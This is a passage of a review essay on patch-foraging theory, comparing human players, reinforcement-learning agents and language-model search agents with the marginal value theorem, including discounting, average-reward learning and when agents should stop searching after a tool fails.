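Opening another box in the same area took 3.4 seconds on average, while moving to a new area and opening a box there took 6.1. At these speeds, a player with 25 seconds and four rich areas has time to open six boxes across two areas. Opening three in each gives 42 coins, compared with 38 for emptying the first area and opening one box in the second.

The researchers calculated the best policy by working backwards from the end of the trial, as biologists do for a bird at dusk. Players opened more boxes in the first area when they had more time, but they sometimes opened too few and sometimes too many. When only two areas were rich, players who started in a rich area left it too early, and those who started in a poor one stayed too long. The best policy was often extreme, such as emptying a rich area or leaving a poor one after a single box, but players chose something in between.

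Players earned significantly less than the optimum in the 50-second trials but not in the 25-second ones. The researchers calculated the optimum from each player's average speed over the whole experiment, although players moved faster in the short trials. This made the standard too low for the short trials and too high for the long ones, so the result does not show that time pressure improved players' decisions.

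Players opened fewer boxes in the first area as the experiment went on, which Simonelli and colleagues interpret as less overstaying. But over the whole experiment, players opened fewer boxes there than the optimal policy would have in three of the four conditions. Their earnings rose with practice at least partly because they found boxes faster.

Another game suggests that people leave patches earlier when time is short. In *BitterBuster* (2026), Kasarda, Bahuguna and colleagues had 60 people search four neighbourhoods for a particular kind of creature, in one 20-minute round and then two 10-minute rounds. In the first round, players left a neighbourhood when its yield had fallen to about their overall average. In the shorter rounds, they left while the yield was still above average. But the long round always came first, so players may have left earlier in the shorter ones because they had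 learned where else to look.

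## Reinforcement learning agents compared with the optimum

Researchers who train an artificial forager choose its currency and gain function, so they can compare it with the optimum more directly than they could an animal. The comparison usually takes four steps.

1. The researcher fixes how quickly a patch's yield falls while the agent is inside it, and makes the yield zero everywhere else.
2. The agent trains with patches at various distances, so that it cannot do well by learning one fixed stay.
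3. The researcher stops the learning and records how long the agent stays in each patch at several distances.
4. From the yield curve and the travel time, the researcher calculates the best stay at each distance and compares it with what the agent did.

Wispinski and colleagues refilled a patch only when the agent entered the other one, so that an agent could not refill a patch by stepping out and straight back in. They also ignored any visit still in progress when an episode ended, because its full length was unknown. The patches faded from white to black as their yield fell, so the agents could see the current yield, much as an animal may see how many apples are left on a tree. The agents still had to learn what they could gain elsewhere.

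In the fourth step, the researcher has to decide whether the optimum should allow for discounting, and whether to use the shortest possible travel time or the time the agent actually takes. Both choices can change how the agent is judged.

### How discounting changes the best stay

Let δ be the *discount rate*, roughly the fraction of its value that a reward loses per step of delay. It equals −ln(discount factor), so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a δ of about 0.01. Let V be the discounted value, on arrival at a fresh patch, of everything the agent will gain from then on. If travel takes t steps, leaving now is worth exp(−δt) × V.

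If the agent stays a moment longer, it gains the current yield but postpones everything that follows its departure. The postponement costs it a fraction δ of the value of leaving per step. It should therefore leave when

g′(T) = δ × exp(−δt) × V

where g′(T) is still the patch's yield after T steps. The right side is what the agent loses by waiting, like the interest that a person gives up by paying money into a bank a day late.

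To find V, suppose that the agent stays T steps in every patch. After each cycle of T + t steps it is back where it started, so

V = G(T) / (1 − exp(−δ(T + t)))

where G(T) is the discounted gain from one visit. For the patch in the worked example, which initially yields 30 units per step and then 1 per cent less with each step, G(T) is 30 × (1 − exp(−(0.01 + δ)T)) / (0.01 + δ). The table shows the solution when travel takes 50 steps.

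| Discount factor | Present value of 100 units due in 50 steps | Best stay (steps) | Loss in long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 86 | 0% |
| 0.999 | 95 | 88 | 0.0% |
| 0.995 | 78 | 96 | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 61 | 109 | 1.6% |
| 0.98 | 36 | 141 | 6.7% |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that stays in a patch for 109 steps is maximising its discounted reward, even though it stays 23 steps longer than the marginal value theorem prescribes. Kane and colleagues similarly used discounting to explain why their rats overstayed, although no one set the rats' discount rate as a designer sets an agent's.

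As the discount factor approaches one, the two rules converge. Discounting within a single cycle becomes negligible, so G(T) is close to the ordinary gain g(T), and 1 − exp(−δ(T + t)) is close to δ(T + t). Then δ × V is close to the long-run rate, g(T) / (T + t), and the leaving rule becomes the marginal value theorem. Shuvaev, Starosta and colleagues proved this for agents that move between depleting sources in *R-learning in actor-critic model...* (2020). *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) traces the more general result, that discounted and average reward agree in this limit, to work by Blackwell in 1962.

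### Training on the average reward

*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that most leading algorithms train agents to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, while researchers usually measure the agents' performance by total or average reward.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, consider discounting a serious mistake for tasks that go on indefinitely. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between 1 unit of reward now and 2 units after five steps. It takes the 1 unit if the discount factor is low and waits for the 2 if it is high. The discount factor therefore changes which policy counts as best, as well as tuning the learning.

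Their main objection concerns agents that cannot represent every possible policy, which includes any agent that uses a neural network in a complicated world. The usual definition of a discounted optimum requires a policy to be at least as good as every other policy in every situation. Among the policies a limited network can represent, there may be none that meets this requirement, because one policy may do better in some situations and another in others. The definition then gives no way to choose between them. The average reward gives each policy a single score, so some policy always scores highest.

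*R-learning*, which Anton Schwartz proposed in 1993, trains an agent on the average reward directly. The agent keeps a running estimate, ρ, of its average reward per step. After each action, it moves its estimate of that action's value towards

reward − ρ + value of the best next action

The agent here subtracts ρ from the reward at every step and does not discount later rewards for delay. ρ is the opportunity cost of time from the marginal value theorem, which the agent learns from experience. If an action takes several steps, the agent subtracts ρ times its duration, which is the same calculation as gain minus R* times the time used.

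*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) reports renewed interest in such methods and proposes estimating the long-run reward rate, ρ, as a harmonic mean of the separate rates. The harmonic mean is the correct way to average speeds over equal distances, but it gives the long-run reward rate only in special cases, such as when every action brings the same reward. If one action brings 10 units in a second and the next brings 1 unit in a second, the agent gains 11 units in two seconds, or 5.5 a second, whereas the harmonic mean of 10 and 1 is about 1.8. The method is designed for rewards and durations that change over time, but an agent that maximises this mean may not maximise its long-run rate.

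Most researchers still use discounting, partly because few average-reward algorithms exist for deep neural networks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates its agents by average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, which researchers understand better. It points out that if the discount factor is close enough to one, the best discounted policy also maximises the average reward. Naik and colleagues accept this in theory but object that how close it must be depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows beforehand. Most discounted algorithms also become less stable as the factor approaches one.

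Shuvaev and colleagues compared both kinds of training with the behaviour of mice. The mice ran between two water ports. Each drop at a port was 80 per cent as large as the one before, and switching ports restored the full amount. When the first drop stayed the same size throughout a session, mice left at a higher yield in sessions with larger first drops, as the marginal value theorem predicts. The researchers then drew the size of the first drop at random from 6, 12 and 18 microlitres. According to the theorem, the mice should leave at the same yield after every first drop, because the average for the whole environment does not change, but they left at a higher yield after a large first drop.

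The artificial agents used an *actor-critic* network, in which the actor sets the probability of each action and the critic estimates how good the current situation is. Agents trained on discounted reward left the port at the same yield whatever the size of the first drop. Agents trained with a form of R-learning behaved like the mice, because they compared the next reward with an average that gave recent rewards more weight. A large first drop temporarily raised that average, so the port's remaining rewards looked poor by comparison.

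A learner of this kind tracks an average but does not maximise the long-run rate. In the worked example, an agent that gives each new step a weight of 0.01 in its running average, and leaves when the yield falls to that average, would leave after about 70 steps instead of the optimal 86, because the rich harvest at the start of the visit still inflates the average. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that such a rule also explains overstaying, because the average can fall along with the current reward, but the rule evidently does not cause overstaying in every environment, since the agent in this example leaves early.

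### Twelve agents in a three-dimensional world

Wispinski and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, first released their study in 2022 and published it in 2023. They describe it as the first test of deep reinforcement learning agents with memory in a complex patch-foraging task. Shuvaev and colleagues' agents had already learned to leave depleting sources, but they only chose between "stay" and "switch", and the only penalty for switching was a smaller next reward. Wispinski and colleagues' agents had to find their way across a flat world 32 metres wide.

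Twelve agents, three with each of four discount factors, trained for 120 million steps each. The distance between patches varied from 5 to 12 metres during training. In the tests it was 6, 8, 10 or 12 metres, with 50 episodes at each distance. On average, the agents stayed in a patch for about 122 steps and took about 58 steps to reach the next one. They stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches.

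The agents overstayed by an average of 15.8 steps relative to the marginal value theorem. Agents with higher discount factors overstayed less, by about 2.8 steps for each increase of 0.001, which is close to the two or three steps implied by the table above. The researchers set the discount factors themselves, so this is good evidence that discounting caused much of the overstaying.

To calculate an optimum that allows for discounting, Wispinski and colleagues simulated an agent that either left at once or stayed one more step. In both cases it then alternated between fixed stays and journeys for 5,000 steps. They looked for the fixed stay at which the two choices had the same discounted value. This solves the equation for the discounted leaving rule numerically.

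The agents stayed only 0.9 steps longer than this optimum on average, which was not significantly different from zero. But they stayed significantly too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left significantly too early when they were 12 metres apart, and these errors partly cancelled in the average. They adjusted to distance in the right direction but not by enough, much like the rats that Gancarz and colleagues tested with two water spouts.

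### An optimum that depends on the agent's own travel

For the standard comparison, Wispinski and colleagues measured each agent's average reward at a given distance and took the optimal time to leave a patch to be the step at which the patch's yield falls to that average. They did not calculate how long an agent that travels as fast as possible should stay. An agent that travels slowly earns a lower average, so its supposed optimum comes later.

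Suppose an agent in the worked example could cross between patches in 50 steps, but wanders and takes 80. If it stays 105 steps in each patch, it earns an average of 10.5 units per step and leaves just as the patch's yield falls to 10.5, so its timing appears perfect. But it loses 17 per cent of the attainable rate, because an agent that travelled directly and stayed 86 steps would earn 12.7 units per step.

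Bad timing affects this measure much less. An agent that crosses in 50 steps but stays for 115 earns 12.4 units per step, and the yield falls to that level after 88 steps. The agent would appear to overstay by 27 steps, when it actually overstays by 29.

Using the agent's own travel time is reasonable if the question is whether it leaves at the right moment given how fast it moves. Biologists do the same when they treat a bird's flight speed as a constraint. But the agent chooses its route as well as when to leave, and both affect its reward. Wispinski and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' routes could be better. The discounted optimum was also calculated from the agents' own travel times, so the average error of 0.9 steps doesn't measure how well they travelled.

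### A resemblance to monkey neurons

Many theories of decision-making propose that an animal acts when a signal in its brain builds up to a threshold. In 2011, Hayden and colleagues reported such signals in the cingulate cortex of monkeys playing a computerised patch-foraging game. The activity rose more steeply when a monkey was about to leave a patch early. When travel between patches took longer, the activity rose more slowly and to a higher threshold.

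Wispinski and colleagues looked for the same patterns in the memory units of one agent across 3,790 patch visits. In an example unit, activity rose more steeply on visits that ended early, for 19 consecutive steps after the agent arrived. When patches were further apart, the activity covered a larger range between arrival and departure but did not rise significantly more slowly. The agent therefore matched only one of the two changes that Hayden and colleagues had found in monkeys.

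The similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers chose this unit from the agent's 256 memory units to illustrate the pattern. At step 20, the correlation between its slope and how late the agent left was only −0.12, so the slope explained between 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in leaving time. The same pattern appeared in a combined measure that accounted for about 14 per cent of the variability in the memory units, but the researchers chose this measure after an exploratory search. They note that their results do not prove that either the agents or animals decide by accumulating a signal.

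### Does a forager need a world model?

Wispinski and colleagues trained *model-free* agents, which learned what to do without learning to predict how the world would respond. A *model-based* agent also learns a *world model*, which makes these predictions, and uses it to choose or practise its actions. Fonseca and colleagues argue that good leaving times come from this ability to look ahead.

Their model-based agent, DreamerV2, learned to predict how its surroundings and rewards would change, and then practised on imagined sequences of 15 steps. They compared it with two model-free algorithms, PPO and R2D2. All three trained for 1.5 million steps on four maps, with patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. The researchers ran the training three times and kept the policy with the highest return in any episode. They tested the policies in 25 episodes on each map.

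DreamerV2's average stay was close to the marginal value theorem's prediction on every map, though it tended to stay slightly too long on at least three of the four. PPO stayed much too long, especially on the map where it should have left soonest. It also wandered between patches, while DreamerV2 took direct routes and earned more reward at every distance. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so the researchers left it out of the tests.

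Fonseca and colleagues ignored discounting when they calculated the optimal stays, but this makes little difference because the journeys are so short. Their formula gives optimal stays of about 24 to 40 steps. DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995 would lengthen these by fewer than two steps, and even a factor of 0.99 would lengthen them by fewer than four, so discounting cannot explain PPO's long stays.

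The travel time matters more. Fonseca and colleagues set it equal to the distance between the patches, which assumes that every agent goes straight across. An agent that takes 15 steps to cover nine squares should stay in a patch for about 50 steps instead of 40, and one that wanders for 50 steps should stay for 86. Some of PPO's apparent overstaying may therefore be the right response to its poor navigation. This would not have counted as an error under Wispinski and colleagues' method, but it counts as an error in timing under Fonseca and colleagues'. Neither method can separate poor timing from poor navigation unless the researcher also reports how long the journeys took.

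A world model could plausibly help because DreamerV2's imagined sequences were longer than any direct journey between the patches, so the agent could practise leaving a faded patch and arriving at a fresh one. When the researchers turned the model's predictions back into images, the images showed patches fading and the layout of the map. This shows that the model captured depletion, but not that the agent needed the model to leave on time.

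The experiment does not isolate the effect of the world model, because DreamerV2 also differs from PPO in its network and training method. The researchers did not tune any of the algorithms, and R2D2's complete failure suggests that the settings may have suited some algorithms better than others. Testing one saved policy 25 times shows how much that policy's performance varies, but not whether another training run would produce an equally good policy.

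The results of Wispinski and colleagues also show that a world model is not necessary. Their model-free agents came close to the discounted optimum on average, after 80 times as many training steps in a different environment. Perhaps world models mainly help agents learn to forage with less experience. To test this, researchers could train agents that differ only in whether they learn a world model, and continue until neither kind improves.

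*Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* cites an argument by Kolling and Akam that purely model-free learning fails to describe common features of how animals leave patches. Even if they are right, their argument concerns how animals decide, and an artificial agent could reach the same leaving times in another way.

### Patches that open on a schedule

In the tasks so far, a fresh patch is available whenever the agent arrives. Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, studied a task in which the agent also has to arrive at the right time. It moves along a track of seven squares with two patches, at least three steps apart. Only one patch yields anything at a time, and they swap every ten steps whatever the agent does. The yield is highest just after a swap and then falls exponentially.

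The best policy is to leave the current patch while it still yields something, in time to reach the other just as it opens. The marginal value theorem does not give this answer, because it assumes that leaving earlier brings the next fresh patch sooner, which is not true here. An agent that followed the theorem and left as soon as its yield fell to the long-run rate might reach the other patch before it opened and have to wait.

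*Prospective learning* is a framework for problems in which the best policy changes predictably over time. The learner tries to do well on what will come next instead of on the average of what it has already seen. Bai and colleagues compared three agents, each with a single life and no resets. A standard actor-critic agent fell well short of the optimum. An agent trained by the prospective method did better but left a few steps too early. A third agent, trained the same way but also given a representation of the current time, followed the same pattern of moves as the optimal policy by the end of training.

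The task requires the information that the clock supplies, because an agent that knows only its position and its last 20 actions has no direct way to tell how soon the patches will swap. Bai and colleagues did not report results for a standard actor-critic agent with a clock, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the prospective method itself. In other tests in the same paper, a clock made of repeating waves worked best when conditions alternated regularly, but a different clock worked best when they drifted steadily. Bai and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

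### Foraging without a known optimum

Some foraging tasks are too complicated for anyone to calculate the best policy. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called ForageWorld, where an agent must stay alive on a 96-by-96 grid. The agent sees only a small area around itself. It eats cows, which wander from fixed starting points and run out locally, and drinks from lakes, which never run dry. Predators chase it, and it has to sleep, when it cannot move.

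The reward depends on the agent's health, food, water and energy. The agent receives 0.5 per step when all four are above half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that falls below half. It therefore gains nothing from eating as fast as possible once it has enough food. In principle, a researcher could find the best policy by working backwards, as biologists do for a bird at dusk, but the calculation would have to cover every combination of the agent's condition, the positions of cows and predators, and the agent's memory of the map.

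Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead studied the agents much as a biologist studies animals. They trained PPO agents with a memory network, then tested them, with learning turned off, in unfamiliar arenas. The agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, then began to return directly to places where they had found food. A statistical analysis of these returns showed that the agents favoured places they had visited more recently and where they had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more cows. The best agents ate only about once every 95 steps and slept for about a quarter of the time.

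The analysis also revealed changes during training that were barely visible in the reward. At first the agents stayed near their starting point and waited for food to come to them. After about 20,000 rounds of training they abruptly began to travel further, balance food against water and make more tools. Without an optimum, however, the researchers could only compare agents with one another, so they could not tell whether an agent stayed too long at one food source or how much reward it lost by doing so.

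PPO is the same model-free algorithm that did badly in Fonseca and colleagues' much simpler game. Given these results, its failure there was probably not due to a general inability to forage without a world model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that their agents showed planning-like behaviour. They could estimate an agent's position from its memory units better than chance, as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

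However, the agents in this analysis were also trained to predict their own position relative to where they started. When the researchers removed this objective, they could no longer estimate positions better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. Predicting one's own position is a much smaller task than predicting how the whole world will change, but it is part of what a world model might do. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can forage competently without a full world model, but it does not show that reward alone taught the agent to keep track of where it was.

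## Language-model agents searching for information

In 1999 Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card applied foraging models to people looking for information. The currency in their *information foraging theory* is valuable information gained per unit of cost. *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) describes the theory as three linked models. The patch model treats a source, such as a website or a database, as a patch and applies the marginal value theorem to it. The diet model covers which kinds of document are worth reading. The third model covers *information scent*, the cues, such as titles and highlighted words, that a searcher uses to judge a source before opening it. The basic food models don't need scent because they assume complete information.

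In a *search agent*, a language model writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Researchers have described these agents in foraging terms more often than they have calculated an optimum for them.

### Collecting documents and answering questions

The analogy works best when the goal is to collect many documents. Each list of search results is then a patch, since the most relevant documents usually come first, and writing a new query corresponds to travel between patches. Suppose that writing a query takes two minutes and reading a result takes one. The first result on each list is relevant 80 per cent of the time, the second 60 per cent, the third 40 and the fourth 30. Reading three results per query yields an average of 1.8 relevant documents every five minutes, or 0.36 a minute. Reading two or four yields 0.35 a minute. The searcher should therefore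 move on after the third result, because reading the fourth would yield only 0.3 relevant documents a minute, less than the average of 0.36.

A language-model agent's search for information resembles foraging only imperfectly. Two queries on the same topic often return the same documents, and a second copy adds nothing, so the long-run rate of information gain tends to fall as the search goes on. Reading also changes what the agent can find next, since one paper may supply a technical term that makes the next query far better.

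Azzopardi and Roegiest think generative AI makes the foraging analogy fit even less well, because someone who asks a language model for a summary and then refines it no longer travels between patches. They compare this to farming. Search agents raise a similar difficulty because the underlying model already contains a great deal of information and can answer some questions without visiting any source.

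Answering a single question is a *stopping problem*. Once the agent has the answer, more evidence for it is worth little, so there is no continuing gain whose rate the agent could maximise. It should keep searching only while the expected improvement in its answer justifies the resources another search would use.

Suppose an agent has a 15 per cent chance of answering correctly from memory, and its search tool has a 50 per cent chance of being broken. If the tool works, each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding the answer. If the tool is broken, no search will find it. The table shows how the agent's prospects change as it searches without success.

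| Fruitless searches so far | Chance that the tool works | Expected gain from one more search (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 21 |
| 1 | 33% | 14 |
| 2 | 20% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 11% | 4.7 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and each search deducts 0.05 points, a search is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 5 percentage points. The agent should stop searching after three failures and answer from memory. It only needs to look one search ahead here because the expected gain falls with each failure. If there is no deduction for searching, the agent should continue until it has just enough time left to answer.

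Now suppose the agent has a long queue of such questions and a fixed number of actions for all of them. Each search and each answer takes one action, so a search on one question uses up an action the agent could use on another. An agent that stops searching after one failure answers 0.181 questions correctly per action, compared with 0.170 if it stops after two failures and 0.150 if it never searches. A search is now worthwhile only if it adds at least 18 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer, and the agent should stop after one failure instead of three. The question and the tool are the same in both cases, so we can't judge whether an agent searches too long without knowing what else it could do with those actions.

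### A search tool that stops working

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when their search tool fails. Each question required two facts from its own collection of ten paragraphs. An agent could take up to eight actions, each a search of the collection, a keyword lookup in an article or a final answer. The researchers simulated failures by replacing the tool's result with a paragraph from another question's collection. Depending on the run, the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, failed from the third result onwards, or recovered after one, two or three failures. Neither leaving at once nor persisting to the end was therefore always right.

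Before each action after the first, the researchers asked the model whether the last result had been useful. They asked in a copy of the conversation that the agent never saw, so that the question would not affect its next action. Wherever they recorded the seven agents' judgments, the models called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Most of the models also usually recognised a relevant paragraph when it first appeared, so they were not simply calling everything useless.

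Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7 per cent of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It answered only one of these on its own, but when the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Overestimating the benefit of further searching does not fully explain this. Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chances if it continued, but Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

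### Separating evidence from elapsed time

If the tool fails from the start, the number of failures equals the number of steps taken, so answering more often after four or five failures than after one or two does not show that agents are responding to the failures. An agent that always answers at its sixth action, whatever it has read, would show the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories of the same length. For example, two agents might each have received five results, one judging all five useless and the other judging only the second useful. Under a rule of answering after five useless results in a row, the first agent would answer and the other would keep searching. The *time-matched contrast*, Δ, is the probability of answering after an unbroken run of useless results, minus the probability after an equally long history with a useful result earlier on. They pooled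 this difference over decisions made after three to six results and excluded the last action, when any agent has a reason to answer.

Δ is zero for an agent that stops after a set time or at a deadline, and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated. The number of consecutive useless results matters more than the total because a search tool's earlier failures are much less informative once it starts working again.

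Without intervention, the four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had values of Δ between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value is ambiguous by itself, because an agent that has already found something useful has good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a model that separates the effect of having found something useful from the effect of accumulating useless results. In the three smallest agents, each further useless result changed the probability of answering by between −0.02 and −0.01, so these agents were not responding to the accumulating evidence.

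### What budgets and rules changed

The original instructions did not tell the agents how many actions they had or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so it may have been reasonable for them to keep searching. In another condition, the researchers told the agents both things, showed a countdown and allowed answers from memory. In a third, they enforced a stopping rule. Once the model had judged five results in a row useless, the program running the agent removed the search actions, so the agent could only answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six patterns of failure.

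| Model | No help | Stated budget | Enforced rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 57.8 |

A stated budget gives about the same success rate as the rule for three of the models and a higher one for Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to answer too early. But the models behaved very differently under the two conditions. When the tool kept failing, the three smaller models with a stated budget gave 51 to 79 per cent of their answers on the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. Qwen3-8B then made 12.0 searches and look-ups per question instead of 5.8, and its success rate with the failing tool went from 20 to 18 per cent. Under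 the enforced rule, it still answered at the sixth action.

Waiting for the deadline is a fault only if searches have a cost. Zhang and colleagues accept that waiting does not reduce success when calls are free and the deadline is known. Under those conditions, an agent that ignores its evidence can score as well as one that uses it. But the first agent would be very wasteful if it had to pay for each call or share a budget among many questions.

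Describing the stopping rule in the instructions had much less effect than enforcing it. Llama-3.1-8B followed the written rule a little (Δ of 0.09, against 0.37 when enforced), as did Qwen3-32B, but the other two open-weight models did not. Showing the three smaller models a running count of their useless results did not make them stop based on that count. Those models also kept answering at the deadline when the instructions included a penalty of 0.05 points per call.

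Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 66 per cent of questions correctly with a stated price, compared with 61 per cent under the enforced rule, although Δ-style comparisons found almost no link between its stopping and the evidence. Part of the difference may come from formatting errors that the researchers fixed before running the price condition. Even so, an agent can score well without basing its decision to stop on the evidence, and a positive Δ does not mean that it stops at the best time.

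The enforced rule is not optimal either. The researchers chose the limit of five using practice questions in which the tool recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered only after five, the rule made agents give up just too soon, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41 to 20 per cent. The best limit depends on how often and how quickly tools recover, much as the best giving-up time depends on what patches contain.

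To measure how much the agents lost, Zhang and colleagues used hindsight to find the best simple policy for when to answer, based on the number of results, the current run of useless ones or both. When calls were free, the best policy for Qwen3-8B was to answer after at most seven results. At 0.05 points per call, it was to answer after three useless results in a row or five results in total, whichever came first. With free calls and no help, the three smaller models had success rates 6 to 13 percentage points below that of the best simple policy. That policy is an actual standard of performance, but it is only the best of a limited set of rules for this particular mixture of failures.

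### Larger models and a second source

The problem is not confined to the small models that most of these agents use. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unaided decisions to stop partly followed the evidence. It still used up its budget on 45 per cent of the questions where the enforced rule took effect, and the rule raised its success rate with a permanently failing tool from 40 to 51 per cent.

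Letting a model reason at length before acting made it stop sooner, but not more selectively. When the tool kept failing, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode answered 97 per cent of questions, up from 11 per cent. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47 per cent of questions before seeing any real result.

Another version of the experiment is closer to a patch problem, because agents could leave the first search tool for a second one instead of giving up. The second tool always worked, but the instructions described it as slower and more expensive. When the first tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95 per cent of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B had done so on only 17 per cent. Llama's success rate was 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the first tool worked. Qwen3-32B did well here, but it hardly needed to accumulate evidence,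 because switching after one bad result is sensible when a reliable alternative is available.

### Training agents when to search

One of the seven agents, Search-R1, was trained to search by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. It still used its whole search budget on 45 per cent of the questions where the tool permanently failed. Other researchers have tried to reward or teach good searching more directly.

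Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, base their system, InForage, explicitly on information foraging theory. They treat retrieved documents as patches and the model's reasoning and queries as scent. If T is the number of steps, which is at least two, the reward for an attempt is

β^(T − 2) × (answer score + α × share of the needed evidence found)

where α and β are numbers between zero and one. The evidence term gives the agent some credit for finding the right documents even if its answer is wrong. To calculate it, the designers need to know which documents a good search should find, so they built a training set of about 20,000 questions with recorded search paths.

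β works like a discount factor for each step. If β were 0.9, another step would be worthwhile only if it raised the sum in brackets by more than 11 per cent. This penalises long searches, but it does not represent the reward the agent could get by working on another question. Qian and Liu neither calculate a best long-run rate nor compare the agent's stopping times with an optimum, so they take their vocabulary and the idea for the reward from foraging theory but do not use it as a standard.

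InForage is an effective way to train agents. It answered an average of 41.0 per cent of questions correctly across eight test sets, compared with 35.6 per cent for the better version of Search-R1 built on the same small model. InForage also had its own training data, so the reward does not account for the whole difference. Removing the evidence term from the reward lowered performance. Removing the step penalty also lowered it on most test sets, but not on the researchers' own set of complicated web questions, which may need longer searches.

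Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, use a rule that looks more like the marginal value theorem. During training, their system estimates how much each search adds, based on whether the results are new and whether they help with the question. If this value stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the system sends the agent a message to stop. It can also send a message to search once more if recent results were valuable but the model's confidence in its answer is still low. The messages become rarer over training, and the finished agent works without them.

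However, Xiong and colleagues set the threshold in advance, as an adjustable setting, instead of deriving it from the rate available elsewhere. The method improved average accuracy by about 9 percentage points over Search-R1, but a threshold that suits these tests could still make the system stop too late when searches require more resources, or too early when they require fewer.

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) teach a model when to stop gathering information by showing it pairs of nearly identical cases. In their medical task, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and a separate model attempts a diagnosis from the conversation so far. The researchers look for an answer that raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They then make a second version of the conversation, replacing the last question and answer with a pair that leaves the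 chance below 30 per cent. They train the model to stop in the first case and continue in the second, with a written explanation of each decision.

Conversations that contain enough information also tend to be long, so a model trained on ordinary examples learned to stop as conversations grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on pairs became much more likely to stop just after the informative answer. Liu and colleagues use training to separate evidence from elapsed time, while Zhang and colleagues do so by comparing histories of equal length.

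CaRT scores models against an "optimal termination point", but in the medical task this is only the first large jump in the chance of a correct diagnosis. Suppose that the sixth answer raises this chance from 20 to 75 per cent and two more answers would raise it to 90. CaRT would still label the sixth answer as optimal, however much time or effort each question takes, although a doctor with time to spare should ask the other two. The label for the mathematics task is closer to a true stopping rule, because it marks a point at which answering succeeds more often than letting the model go on reasoning.

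### Continuing a list or starting a new one

Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, return to the problem of collecting many documents. At each step, an agent can either read the next document on an existing list of results (*select*) or create a new list and read its first document (*spawn*). A policy chooses between the two, and its score is the number of relevant documents it finds within a fixed number of readings. This is very close to a patch problem, although Huo and colleagues describe it as sequential decision-making rather than foraging.

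An agent's search differs from the foraging described by the marginal value theorem in two important ways. The agent can return to an old list of results exactly where it left off, and a new list takes no time beyond reading its first document. With no travel time and an endless supply of equally good lists, an agent should read only the top document of each. Real queries return overlapping results and run out of new material, so the difficult part is knowing whether another query would find anything new.

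Huo and colleagues compared four policies on a standard collection of test queries. The first was to read a single list of results from the top. The second was to write several queries at the start and move among their lists, returning first to any list that had just produced a relevant document. The third was to abandon each list after five irrelevant documents and write a new query. The fourth was to do the same up to a limit on new lists, then go back to the old ones. When the number of documents read was fixed, the second policy combined with one of the stronger search methods gave the best result overall.

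In a further test, each search stopped after a set number of consecutive irrelevant documents. The policy that moved among several lists again found the largest share of relevant documents, but it also read more, because each relevant document restarted the count. Reading a single list was the least efficient policy. Huo and colleagues did not calculate the best possible policy, so these results rank the four policies but do not show how far the best one falls short of the optimum.

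### Persistence without a calculated optimum

Under the marginal value theorem, effort already spent in a patch is no reason to stay there. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gives search agents ready-made records of earlier searches to test whether they follow this principle. Eight of nine models changed strategy less often after a record of dead ends than after a neutral record of similar length. The difference was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and larger for the eighth, a Qwen model. Dead ends should make an agent more willing to try something else, so the result resembles the human sunk-cost effect. However, many trials ended before the agent reached a search with genuine results, and most agents that did reach one changed strategy.

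*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B in any of twelve versions of a written test. The two results are compatible, since a model may give the textbook answer to a familiar kind of problem and still persist when its context contains a long record of its own work. But the studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation remains untested.

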